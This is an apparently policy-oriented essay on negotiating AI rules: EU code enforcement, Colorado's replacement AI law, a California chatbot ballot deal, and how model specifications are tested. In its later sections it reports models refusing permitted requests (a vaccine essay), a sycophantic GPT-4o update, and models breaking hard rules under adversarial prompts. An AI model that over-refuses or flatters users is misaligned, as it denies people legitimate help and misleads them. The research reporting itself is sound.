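The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model taken off the market. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes technical conversations with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the stronger powers if these conversations are not enough.

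The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. The code has therefore become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

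In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That month, three civil society organizations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to enforce the code fully. They warned that its most demanding parts rely on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

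Much of the code is still open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, is a legal analysis of a single commitment, the one about responsibility for risk. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they can regularly discuss what their commitments mean and how to apply the code consistently. Civil society groups have seats on a separate advisory forum for the whole AI Act. In November, its members elected a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch, and they are considering whether to advise on AI companions.

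### What did a credible law change?

Walking out had very different consequences in the two negotiations. In 2013 the chairs of the Do Not Track group decided against the advertisers, who left and went on tracking people. Without a law to bind them, the advertisers were close to the (7, 1) case in the earlier example, where the developer does well if talks fail and so can reject almost anything. In 2025 the chairs of the EU code kept provisions that Meta objected to. Meta refused to sign, which left it with the same legal duties and less certainty about how to meet them. Most of its large American competitors signed.

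Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion could save €30 million by ignoring its duties under the AI Act. The maximum fine would be €3 billion, so even a 1% chance of paying it would cancel out the saving. An advertiser that ignored Do Not Track without having promised to honor it faced no fine.

But companies will have less reason to take the code seriously when its drafters revise it if they come to expect that the Commission won't fine them. During the drafting, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, and President Trump threatened retaliation after Brussels announced a fine for Google under another law. The AI Office has 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

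Three cases can't prove that the law made the difference. The EU also had independent drafters and a legal deadline, and many of the companies were already publishing their own safety policies. The later history of tracking signals is better evidence. Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is a browser signal that works much like Do Not Track, but California law requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought partly because it had ignored the signal. The technology had hardly changed, but the signal now had a legal meaning and the state could punish companies for ignoring it.

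Participants were still unequal under the AI Act, and the inequality arguably mattered more because the code was worth lobbying over. The Act also made it harder for critics to leave. The groups that abandoned NTIA's talks gave up some influence over guidelines that companies could ignore. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the EU process too, but others stayed because they feared that the code would be weaker without them and that companies could then use it to show that they had obeyed the law.

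The Act also left the participants with less to settle. The privacy groups and the trade associations could not agree on whether companies should need consent to identify strangers, and no higher authority had decided the question. In the EU, the legislature had already decided that developers must assess systemic risks, so the chairs could work on how they should do it. New York's law on companion chatbots likewise bars chatbots from flattering children. Developers, teachers and parents could still usefully negotiate what counts as flattery, and the developers couldn't end the negotiation by insisting on having no rule.

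## What happened when rules for AI itself were negotiated?

Developers who helped shape the EU code knew that the AI Act would apply to them whatever happened in the talks. Colorado had also passed an AI law before its negotiations began, but the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed it, so neither side could be sure it would take effect.

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required developers and the organizations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but asked legislators to reduce the burdens of its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute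 Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Two attempts to revise the law failed. A task force of 26, including lobbyists and four lawmakers, worked on it through the second half of 2024 and reported more disagreement than agreement. In August 2025 two competing bills failed, mainly over liability. One would have made developers and users of AI jointly and severally liable, which generally lets someone who wins a lawsuit collect the whole award from either company. If a court awarded a rejected job applicant $100,000 and put 20% of the blame on the software's developer, the developer might still have had to pay all of it. Legislators instead postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026.

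### A smaller group, meeting in private

That October, Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group. It had 19 voting members and two nonvoting members, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025), and only five of them had served on the first task force. Lawmakers and lobbyists were excluded this time. Berrick Abramson of Confluence Strategies, a professional facilitator, ran the talks.

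The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) reported that the group had 18 members in three blocs: AI developers, companies and agencies that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups. It also said the format resembled one the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed in August. The resemblance is a mild reason to suspect that the process favored business, although using a neutral facilitator doesn't obviously do so.

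Press reports named some of the participants. The table shows what each thought of the group's agreement, and the position the legislature recorded for them or their organization at the first hearing on the resulting bill.

| Participant | View of the agreement in March 2026 | Position at the hearing in May |
|---|---|---|
| Loren Furman, Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Hoped most of it would stay intact | Amend |
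| Colorado Technology Association | Yes, with revisions | Support |
| Adam Burrows, Range Ventures, a venture capital firm | Yes, as written | Not listed |
| Roger Gose, Colorado Association of School Executives | Hoped for no major changes | Support |
| Anaya Robinson, American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado | Unsure that the group could stay together | Support |
| Marissa Molina, Community Economic Defense Project, an advocacy group | "Real progress" | Support |

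The group covered the affected interests fairly well. School districts had a seat, and Gose could explain that small and medium-sized districts didn't have the staff to comply with the 2024 law. (The student-loan committee had nobody to do this for nursing.) The group did less well on accountability. Advocacy groups spoke for job applicants and tenants, who hadn't chosen them, and the governor who picked the members had publicly called for a lighter law.

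Federal negotiating committees generally have to meet in public, but this group met in private. Privacy probably made it easier for negotiators to suggest concessions without angering their own members. It also kept tenants from finding out who had traded away a protection, or for what.

### What each side gave up

The group announced its agreement on March 17, 2026. The framework dropped the 2024 law's requirements to assess the impact of AI systems, run a risk-management program and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general (Mayer Brown, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, 2026). Burrows called the end of the compliance and reporting requirements a huge win for businesses and consumers.

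In return, companies accepted duties toward the people their systems evaluate. For example, a landlord who uses a program to score rental applications would have to tell applicants about it beforehand. If the program contributed to an applicant's rejection, the landlord would have 30 days to explain its role. The applicant could correct a false eviction record and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The developer would have to tell the landlord about the program's known limitations and the uses to avoid.

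However, the right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* observed that this wording doesn't appear to guarantee a review. An employer that rejects 40,000 applicants a year could say that spending 15 minutes on each would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time employees. But if only 5% of them asked for a review, the reviews would take 500 hours. The agreement did not settle which estimate should be used to judge what is reasonable.

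The members replaced joint liability with relative fault. The developer in the earlier example would owe $20,000 of the $100,000, or nothing if the employer had used the software in a way the developer never intended or marketed. Burrows, who was a go-between along with Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project, said in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) that liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours of discussion.

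Individuals could not sue under the new framework itself. Furman was particularly happy about this and about the liability terms, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The advocates had failed to win a right to sue, which the 2024 law didn't provide either.

Civil-rights groups may have given up a stronger law that was due to take effect in three months because they doubted it would survive. Suppose they valued the 2024 law at 10 points, the compromise at 5 and having no law at 0. They would do better with the compromise if they thought the 2024 law had less than a 50% chance of surviving. Legislators had already postponed it once, and Furman had said in October that she would support another delay if the talks failed. President Trump had criticized Colorado by name in an executive order on state AI laws. The day before the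 agreement, the *Washington Post* reported that his administration was working with House Republicans to block state AI rules altogether.

Business had a reason to settle too, because the 2024 law would take effect in June if the legislature did nothing. The same threat had not produced a settlement in 2025, so the new format may have helped. But by March the deadline was also closer and the political pressure greater, and one success isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

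### Unanimous, with caveats

Polis called the agreement unanimous, but Coltrain and Klamann (2026) reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every participant had also voted for "targeted revisions". Burrows was one of the few who accepted the text as it stood. Members were still arguing the night before the announcement, when Furman suggested another delay. One of the late disputes was over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers completely.

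Brianna Titone, a state representative who sponsored the 2024 law, said in KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) that there were "many caveats to their 'yes' votes". A member who votes yes with revisions may be supporting a version that only that member has in mind, and 19 such versions could be quite different. Still, a vote like this can be useful when the legislature has to rewrite the text anyway, because legislators learn that nobody wants to stop the process.

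The bill, SB 26-189, reached the Senate on May 1. Its first hearing was four days later, and Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness as opposed. Nine organizations testified in support:

- the ACLU of Colorado
- the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition
- the Community Economic Defense Project
- the Colorado Technology Association
- the Colorado Education Association
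- the Colorado Association of School Executives
- the Colorado Hospital Association
- the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative
- the state chapter of the American College of Emergency Physicians

Another nine asked for amendments. They were a local of the Communications Workers of America, the Boulder Area Labor Council, Consumer Reports, Data & Society, Towards Justice, the Women's Foundation of Colorado, the American Innovators Network, the Consumer Data Industry Association and the Colorado Chamber. However, Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) described the Chamber as supporting the bill. Axios reported that some critics wanted easier terms for developers and others wanted more protection for users.

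The bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 law. He told colleagues, "I am not happy with the end-all product of this bill". Several other legislators voted for it despite reservations about its weaker rules, and one said that "some regulation is better than none", as The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* reported. On May 14, Polis signed the bill, 13 days after its introduction.

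### Did business capture the rules?

The replacement is much closer to what business wanted than the 2024 law was. But without the talks, the law might have been postponed again, which would have left Coloradans with no protection. The ACLU and the disability coalition knew the bill's terms and still testified for it.

The business members also disagreed with one another. Small companies and school districts feared penalties for bias in software they had bought, so they wanted developers to be held more responsible, while developers wanted more of the responsibility to fall on buyers. This disagreement probably protected consumers a little, because each side had a reason to hold the other accountable.

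The legislature changed the deal as well, and some of its changes favored consumers:

| | March agreement | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a violation before penalties | 90 days | 60 days if correction is possible; not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations; the right ends in 2030 |
| Contracts between developers and users | Remain enforceable | Void if they shield a party from liability for its own discrimination |

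Without the ban on shielding, a large developer could have agreed to relative fault and then used its standard contract to make every small customer pay the developer's share. Hospitals and insurers, however, did well. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that the law largely exempts health organizations covered by federal privacy rules, except in employment decisions. The law also treats insurers that already follow a Colorado law on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business.

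This looks like a compromise that favored industry, rather than capture. The advocates had a weak alternative, and the legislature could still add protections the group had left out. But the legislature had less than two weeks to consider the bill, so people outside the group had little time to find its weak points.

### Rules for organizations, not for chatbots

SB 26-189 regulates how organizations use automated decisions, so it isn't really a behavior specification. For example, it sets what a landlord must disclose and offer after a program scores a tenant, but not how the program should score them. It also excludes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, provided their terms of use forbid using them for these decisions and nobody markets or configures them for that purpose.

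In May 2026, the legislature also passed a separate law on chatbots, HB 26-1263. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says that operators will have to estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is not human, and protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. The law also requires protocols for suicide and self-harm and forbids operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general is writing rules for both at once.

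### The conflict after the agreement

Elon Musk's company xAI, which the press had not named as a participant, sued on April 9, three weeks after the group's announcement. It argued that the 2024 law was unconstitutionally vague and violated the First Amendment by requiring AI systems to produce outputs that matched Colorado's views. The US Justice Department joined the case and argued that the duty to reduce discrimination violated the Equal Protection Clause.

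The bill's sponsors said that repealing the 2024 law would make the lawsuit moot, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). Their argument was reasonable, since the replacement dropped the duty of care that both challengers attacked. If the case does end for that reason, the lesson for negotiation is fairly limited, because lawmakers can reliably avoid a company's lawsuit by removing the rule it objects to, with or without a facilitator.

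But xAI already had a court order that covered the replacement. On April 27, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing either law against violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion xAI had yet to file. Lawyers disagree about when that motion was due. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the new law's signing and arrived at June 11. The Chambers guide counted from the end of the attorney general's rulemaking. The order, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026), fits the second reading better because it refers to "final adoption of rulemaking" implementing the old law or its replacement. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) notes that the attorney general had also told the court he did not intend to enforce either law until the rulemaking was over.

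On that reading, if the attorney general adopts the rules on December 31, xAI will have until January 28 to file. If the court then takes 60 days to decide, the attorney general will be unable to act on anything a company does before April 13. As of early December 2026, no motion appears to have been publicly reported. Companies still have to plan for January 1, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described in late November as the real start of the compliance era for automated decisions.

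The compromise did not end the federal government's complaints either. In July, a Trump administration proposal targeting state AI laws still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

Meanwhile, the attorney general's rules reopened several questions the agreement had left vague. His office published a draft in August and a revised one on October 6, then held a hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes and more time.

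One dispute is over when a program "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the law applies. Under the statute, the program's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The October draft presumes material influence if a person reviewed the output and then reached a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation.

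Suppose a loan officer reads every file carefully and independently, and agrees with the program on 90 of 100 applications. The presumption would cover all 90, even if the program never changed the officer's mind. The lender could rebut it by showing that the officer had really reviewed the file. If there were no presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove what the officer would have decided without the program, which is nearly impossible from outside the bank. So the choice is mostly about who has to produce the evidence, which the lender has.

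The two sides also disagree about how specifically companies must identify their data sources. The draft would make companies name the data brokers, courts, schools and others that supplied the information. Crenshaw argued that categories such as "public records" should be enough, and that tracing every source may be impossible for companies with many suppliers. But a tenant can't correct a false eviction record if she knows only that it came from "public records."

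Consumer groups, by contrast, criticized the same draft as too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling the rules a positive step that still let companies evade responsibility.

These objections suggest that the group reached consensus partly by using phrases that each side could read its own way, as the negotiators of the EPA's gasoline rule did. They don't mean the agreement failed, since written comments are a normal part of rulemaking and none of the participants named in the press appears to have sued.

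The process was fairly quick. The deadline for the final rules is 444 days after Polis's letter convening the group, compared with a median of 651 days for federal negotiated rules. Counting from the first task force in June 2024, the total is more than 900 days.

Nobody can judge whether the law will last until it takes effect. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, leaves office within days of the deadline for his rules, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce them. Weiser's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw pointed out that this doesn't bind later decisions. From 2028 the attorney general must publish annual reports on enforcement, which should give a better idea of how much the new rights matter in practice.

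### A deal between two parties in California

OpenAI and Common Sense Media negotiated over something much closer to a behavior specification. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a chatbot bill sponsored by Common Sense Media because he said it might end up barring minors from chatbots altogether. Common Sense Media then proposed a state ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On January 9, 2026, they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI helped fund the campaign.

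The merged measure included limits on simulated romance and emotional dependency, both of which concern what a chatbot says to a child.

Both sides had good reason to avoid a contest. If California's voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so each side would have had to campaign for its own text and against the other. Suppose each valued its own text at 10 points and its rival's at 2, and a campaign cost 3. With even odds, and assuming one of the two would pass, each could expect

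0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 3 = 3

points from fighting. A merged text worth 6 to both would be clearly better. But if OpenAI's money gave it a 75% chance of winning, it could expect 5 points from a fight and Common Sense Media only 1. OpenAI could then hold out for a weaker text, and Common Sense Media might sensibly accept it.

The real odds are unknown. A company defending its own rules for children's chatbots might have lost to a well-known children's charity even if it had spent far more. The example shows only that OpenAI's budget could have affected the text before anybody bought an advertisement. A group that depends on its negotiating partner to pay for the campaign may also find it harder to withdraw later.

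Teenagers took no part in this deal, as is usual, and most of them could not have voted on it. OpenAI's competitors took no part either, although a state law on chatbots would also apply to them. A large developer might accept a costly requirement partly because a smaller rival would find it harder to meet. In Colorado, by contrast, developers had to bargain with the hospitals, schools and small businesses that used their products, any of which could object to terms that suited only the largest companies.

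Keeping a wider group in agreement takes more work, because 19 negotiators form 171 pairs who might disagree, while two form only one. Colorado's group needed five months and 11 drafts, and still left several important phrases undefined. Two parties who know what they want can write a more specific text. A specific limit on simulated romance is more useful to the people who train a chatbot than a general promise to protect children.

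A coalition that included EPIC objected to the merged measure. Outsiders had good reason to examine it closely, because California's legislature can't amend a statute passed by voters without their approval unless the statute itself allows it. This would make both good rules and loopholes harder to change. A supporter could reply that rules OpenAI had accepted were more likely to pass than stricter ones it was spending money to defeat.

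EPIC also objected to Colorado's draft rules, but there it could ask the attorney general to change a single paragraph. Once a measure is on the ballot, voters can only accept or reject the whole text. A parent who liked the measure's limits on romance but thought it too weak in other respects would have to decide which mattered more.

California continued to legislate on the subject after the deal, and in September 2026 Newsom signed the age-check law discussed earlier. Neither that law nor the New York law, which Common Sense Media helped develop, depends on OpenAI's consent.

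## Could an agreed text tell a model how to behave?

Suppose a developer, a parents' group and some teenagers agree that "the chatbot must not foster emotional dependency in minors", a clause much like one in the measure OpenAI negotiated in California. Somebody still has to decide how the chatbot should reply in particular conversations. If the negotiators agree on nothing more detailed than that clause, the developer's staff will make most of the decisions that matter to a teenager.

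### From the sentence to the chatbot

OpenAI has already taken a similar rule through every stage. In October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

A rule first needs a rank that determines whether users can override it. OpenAI put this section among the Model Spec's hard rules. If it were a default, a lonely teenager might have been able to override it by asking the chatbot to be more affectionate.

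Next, somebody has to define dependency. OpenAI writes detailed guides for training and testing, which it calls taxonomies, and has outside experts review them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This wording moves much of the discretion from the negotiators to the developer, because "at the expense of" could mean anything from missing one football practice to dropping out of school. The developer also has to decide how to apply the word "minors". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that its system estimates users' ages, so OpenAI has to choose how sure the system must be before it treats someone as a minor.

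The developer then trains the model. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its mental health work, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's replies. But a trained model may still not follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave badly in new situations. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's rules.

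OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Its automated graders rated the model as 97% compliant, compared with 50% for the previous version. These scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own definition. When clinicians rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a different panel might have set a different standard.

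OpenAI also keeps correcting the rule after release. It added its principles for teenagers in December 2025 and revised them in August 2026. The model now shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it is sentient or has personal feelings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Negotiators who had agreed on the original sentence would have had to ask twice in ten months whether OpenAI was carrying out their agreement or changing it.

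Some causes of dependency lie outside the model. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec doesn't cover the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. For example, an app could send a lonely boy a notification every evening even if its chatbot never called itself a friend.

Another approach leaves more of the decision to the model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with cultivating good values, and says the company wants Claude to have the wisdom to behave well in all circumstances. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) had criticized Anthropic's earlier approach for leaving the AI's intended behavior unspecified, because the AI decided how to balance conflicting principles. Good judgment may well handle a strange situation better than a rule written for a different one. But negotiators can't inspect a model's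 judgment by reading a document, so they would depend even more on testing.

### Why negotiators choose vague words

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A "complete contingent contract" would say what each party must do and what it gets in every possible situation. Nobody can write one for people, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that nobody can write one for an AI system either. People can't foresee every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time. Some terms are also useless because no court could check whether a party had kept them.

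Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to learn more and renegotiate, or trust a court to fill the gap later with better information. Someone who knows about a gap may keep quiet because raising it would put them at a disadvantage, as in the case of the EPA official who noticed that chemical companies were overlooking their compressors. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such strategic motives apply less obviously to AI, since designers don't bargain with machines over the machines' goals. But people do bargain with one another over a negotiated specification, so these motives apply directly there.

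Negotiators may all prefer vague wording if each is optimistic about how it will be interpreted. Suppose a developer and a parents' group agree on how a model should handle 80 of 100 possible conversations and disagree about the other 20. If each expects its own reading of a vague sentence to prevail in 70% of the disputed conversations, each expects to get its way in 14 of them. Both would rather sign that sentence than a precise rule that gives each side ten, although they can't both get their way in 14 of the 20.

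The developer will probably win most disputes over what an agreed text leaves open, because it trains the model. A standard result in economics is that the right to decide what a contract leaves open should go to the party whose unwritten decisions most affect the parties' joint profit. This would often be the developer. But the result considers only the parties' profit, so it doesn't account for the interests of a teenager who was never a party.

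Giving a committee the right to interpret "dependency" might not change much either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. The committee could have formal authority while the developer kept real authority, because only the developer could see the conversations.

People usually manage quite well under incomplete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes with a person paid to do the same job. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the person walks around it because they know the job includes unwritten terms about breaking things. Current chatbots have learned a lot about such terms from human writing. That helps when everyone agrees on the terms, but parents and teenagers often have different unwritten terms about privacy,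 and common sense can't settle whose a chatbot should follow.

Vague words can do more harm when a model applies them than when people do. If a hundred school counselors read "dependency" differently, each one's mistakes affect the pupils at one school, but a chatbot applies roughly the same reading to everyone. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or 150,000 of every 100 million. If the negotiators had not agreed how to treat a tenth of them, the developer would be deciding for 15,000 people a week before any committee could meet.

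OpenAI says its specification should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and that ambiguity does more harm as models spread. This is good advice, but a committee that needs unanimity has a strong incentive to ignore it, since agreeable language may be all its members will sign. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) say in *Full-Stack Alignment* that writing values as plain text leads to "constant post-hoc patching when vague principles fail in new contexts". They would prefer a structured record of what people value and why, though they concede this is still mostly theoretical.

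### How models read an ambiguous text

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps and conflicts in specifications by giving models requests that set two good values against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests for each pair, including versions in which the user clearly favored one value. In one of these, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph with no caveats promising that moving to cloud computing will "definitely" halve the company's costs.

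From more than 410,000 usable requests, the researchers selected a varied set of more than 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and an automated process scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

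These totals don't show that any specification is ambiguous, because companies may want their models to behave differently and the researchers designed the requests to cause trouble. Better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three models, including one of the five, read the whole Model Spec and judged the answers by majority vote. The judges faulted all five models on only 0.7% of requests when the answers were similar, but on 9.7% when the answers differed most. If five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed.

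Zhang and colleagues then read examples and found several kinds of problem. Some principles conflicted, such as assuming the user's best intentions and refusing requests that could be dangerous. Others were open to interpretation. Two models took opposite sides on whether a business should charge less in poorer regions, and both broke the rule to be objective, which is hard to follow on a moral question. The text also lacked detail. When a frightened user asked how to make a gun from household items, all five models refused and the judges passed them all, though only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

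The judges also read the text differently. One faulted 48% of the answers and the other two about 36% each. Two judges guessing at those rates would have agreed about 52% of the time on average. The actual average was 72%, which is only about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In one case, they disagreed about a science curriculum for a homeschooling parent who wanted no evolution or climate change in it. One judge passed it because everything in it was true, and another failed it because of what it left out.

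Some failures, however, do not come from the text. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they were supposed to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Rewording that instruction might not have changed what the models had learned.

Newer OpenAI models follow the company's Model Spec better than GPT-4o did. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested 225 of its clauses with 596 prompts. GPT-4o complied with 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. Each prompt came with a short note on what compliance meant in that situation. These notes made the automated grader more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec should have been enough. Negotiators who leave such notes to the developer therefore let it decide part of the rule. Guo and Wolfe caution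 that the prompts were simple and not designed to trick the model.

Compliance looks worse under more pressure. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested each rule with four prompts, from a plain request to an adversarial one. GPT-4o broke hard rules in the Model Spec on 58 of 160 prompts, whereas two Claude models broke hard rules in Anthropic's constitution on 3 of 175. The Claude models failed about 19% of the prompts based on OpenAI's hard rules, so part of this difference arose because the constitution was easier to follow. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT, was also older than the version of the Model Spec that Rhodes and Singer used. On a smaller set of the same prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 broke 32% of OpenAI's hard rules and GPT-4o broke 42%.

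These rates are probably too high, because the researchers' method tended to drop qualifications from the rules. They also depended on which AI judge graded the models. One model's overall score varied by nearly 22 points out of 100 across three judges, although the judges ranked the models in almost the same order. A negotiated promise of "90% compliance" would therefore mean little unless the parties also chose the judge. A promise that each new model will score higher than the last, on the same test with the same judge, would be easier to check.

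Rhodes and Singer also counted the rules that a model could obey or break in a single response. These made up 68% of the rules in the two companies' specifications but 32% of those in a group of AI laws that included Colorado's. Negotiators who want to govern what a chatbot says would therefore do better to start from a company's specification than from a statute.

### Five conversations about dependency

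Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) quotes two people who could probably both sign the clause on dependency. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, argued that teenagers will go to less safe models if nobody builds a safe space for them. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, had said that companion chatbots "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency". Jonas could read the clause as describing a well-made chatbot for teenagers, while Steyer could read it as a reason to keep teenagers away from companion chatbots altogether.

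Their disagreement is easier to see in particular conversations. The answers in this table are invented, but reasonable people could give them.

| Conversation | A developer might want the chatbot to | A parent might want it to | A teenager might want it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl of 15 says she likes talking to it more than to people | Thank her, encourage friendships and ask what makes it easier | Encourage friendships and ask nothing | Listen, and leave her friends out of it |
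| A boy of 14 has talked about a breakup for two hours a night for three weeks | Suggest a break | End the session after an hour | Keep talking, because he can't sleep |
| A girl of 17 who is afraid of her father asks it to stop sending her to her parents | Suggest another adult and a helpline | Keep suggesting a parent unless she describes abuse | Drop the subject |
| A boy of 13 practices Spanish with a character who calls him her best friend | Avoid the word "friend" | Carry on, since it's homework | Carry on, and remember the character tomorrow |
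| A girl of 16 asks for help using it less | Offer a daily limit that she can switch off | Set a limit that only a parent can switch off | Set the limit without telling her parents |

The first conversation is close to one that OpenAI published in 2025 as an example of a good reply. The chatbot said it was "really glad" the user enjoyed talking to it, encouraged contact with other people, and asked what made talking to it feel easier. If it said this to a teenager today, "really glad" might break OpenAI's own rule against suggesting personal feelings, and the question might break New York's rule against unprompted questions about a child's feelings. Mental health experts had helped with OpenAI's work on such replies, but people's views of a good answer changed within a year.

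The case of the boy with the breakup shows that testing single replies isn't enough. Every reply could be kind and sensible, and he might still be up until one in the morning for the twenty-first night in a row. The developer would need some record of earlier sessions to notice the pattern. If the negotiators thought of it, they could let the developer record the hours he spent but not what he said, which might satisfy both a rule on dependency and a rule on memory.

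In the Spanish lesson, the developer is stricter than the parent because a flat ban on the word "friend" is easy to test, while a parent can see that a character in a language exercise is harmless. The cases of the two older girls raise a different question, whether the clause only protects teenagers from the chatbot or also gives parents a right to know about their children's use of it. OpenAI's principles for teenagers don't settle this. OpenAI promises to put teenagers' safety first, but also to "treat teens like teens", neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults.

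If the parties had agreed only on the principle, each side would have thought it had won. With the conversations in front of them, they can trade. The parent might give up the forced ending after an hour if the developer dropped the follow-up question in the first conversation. The developer might allow characters in schoolwork to act as friends, as long as they never said they missed the user. The specification could include these compromises as examples beside the principle. If nobody would compromise on the girl who fears her father, the parties could record the disagreement and name someone to decide in the meantime.

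Negotiating over cases also makes failure more likely. A group that could agree on one sentence in an afternoon might spend months on five sample conversations, then disband because it can't agree on the third. That could leave teenagers with no rule, so a vague agreement is sometimes better, particularly if someone the parties trust will interpret it, but it is a poor choice if the interpreter is one of the parties.

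### What would make the agreement bind?

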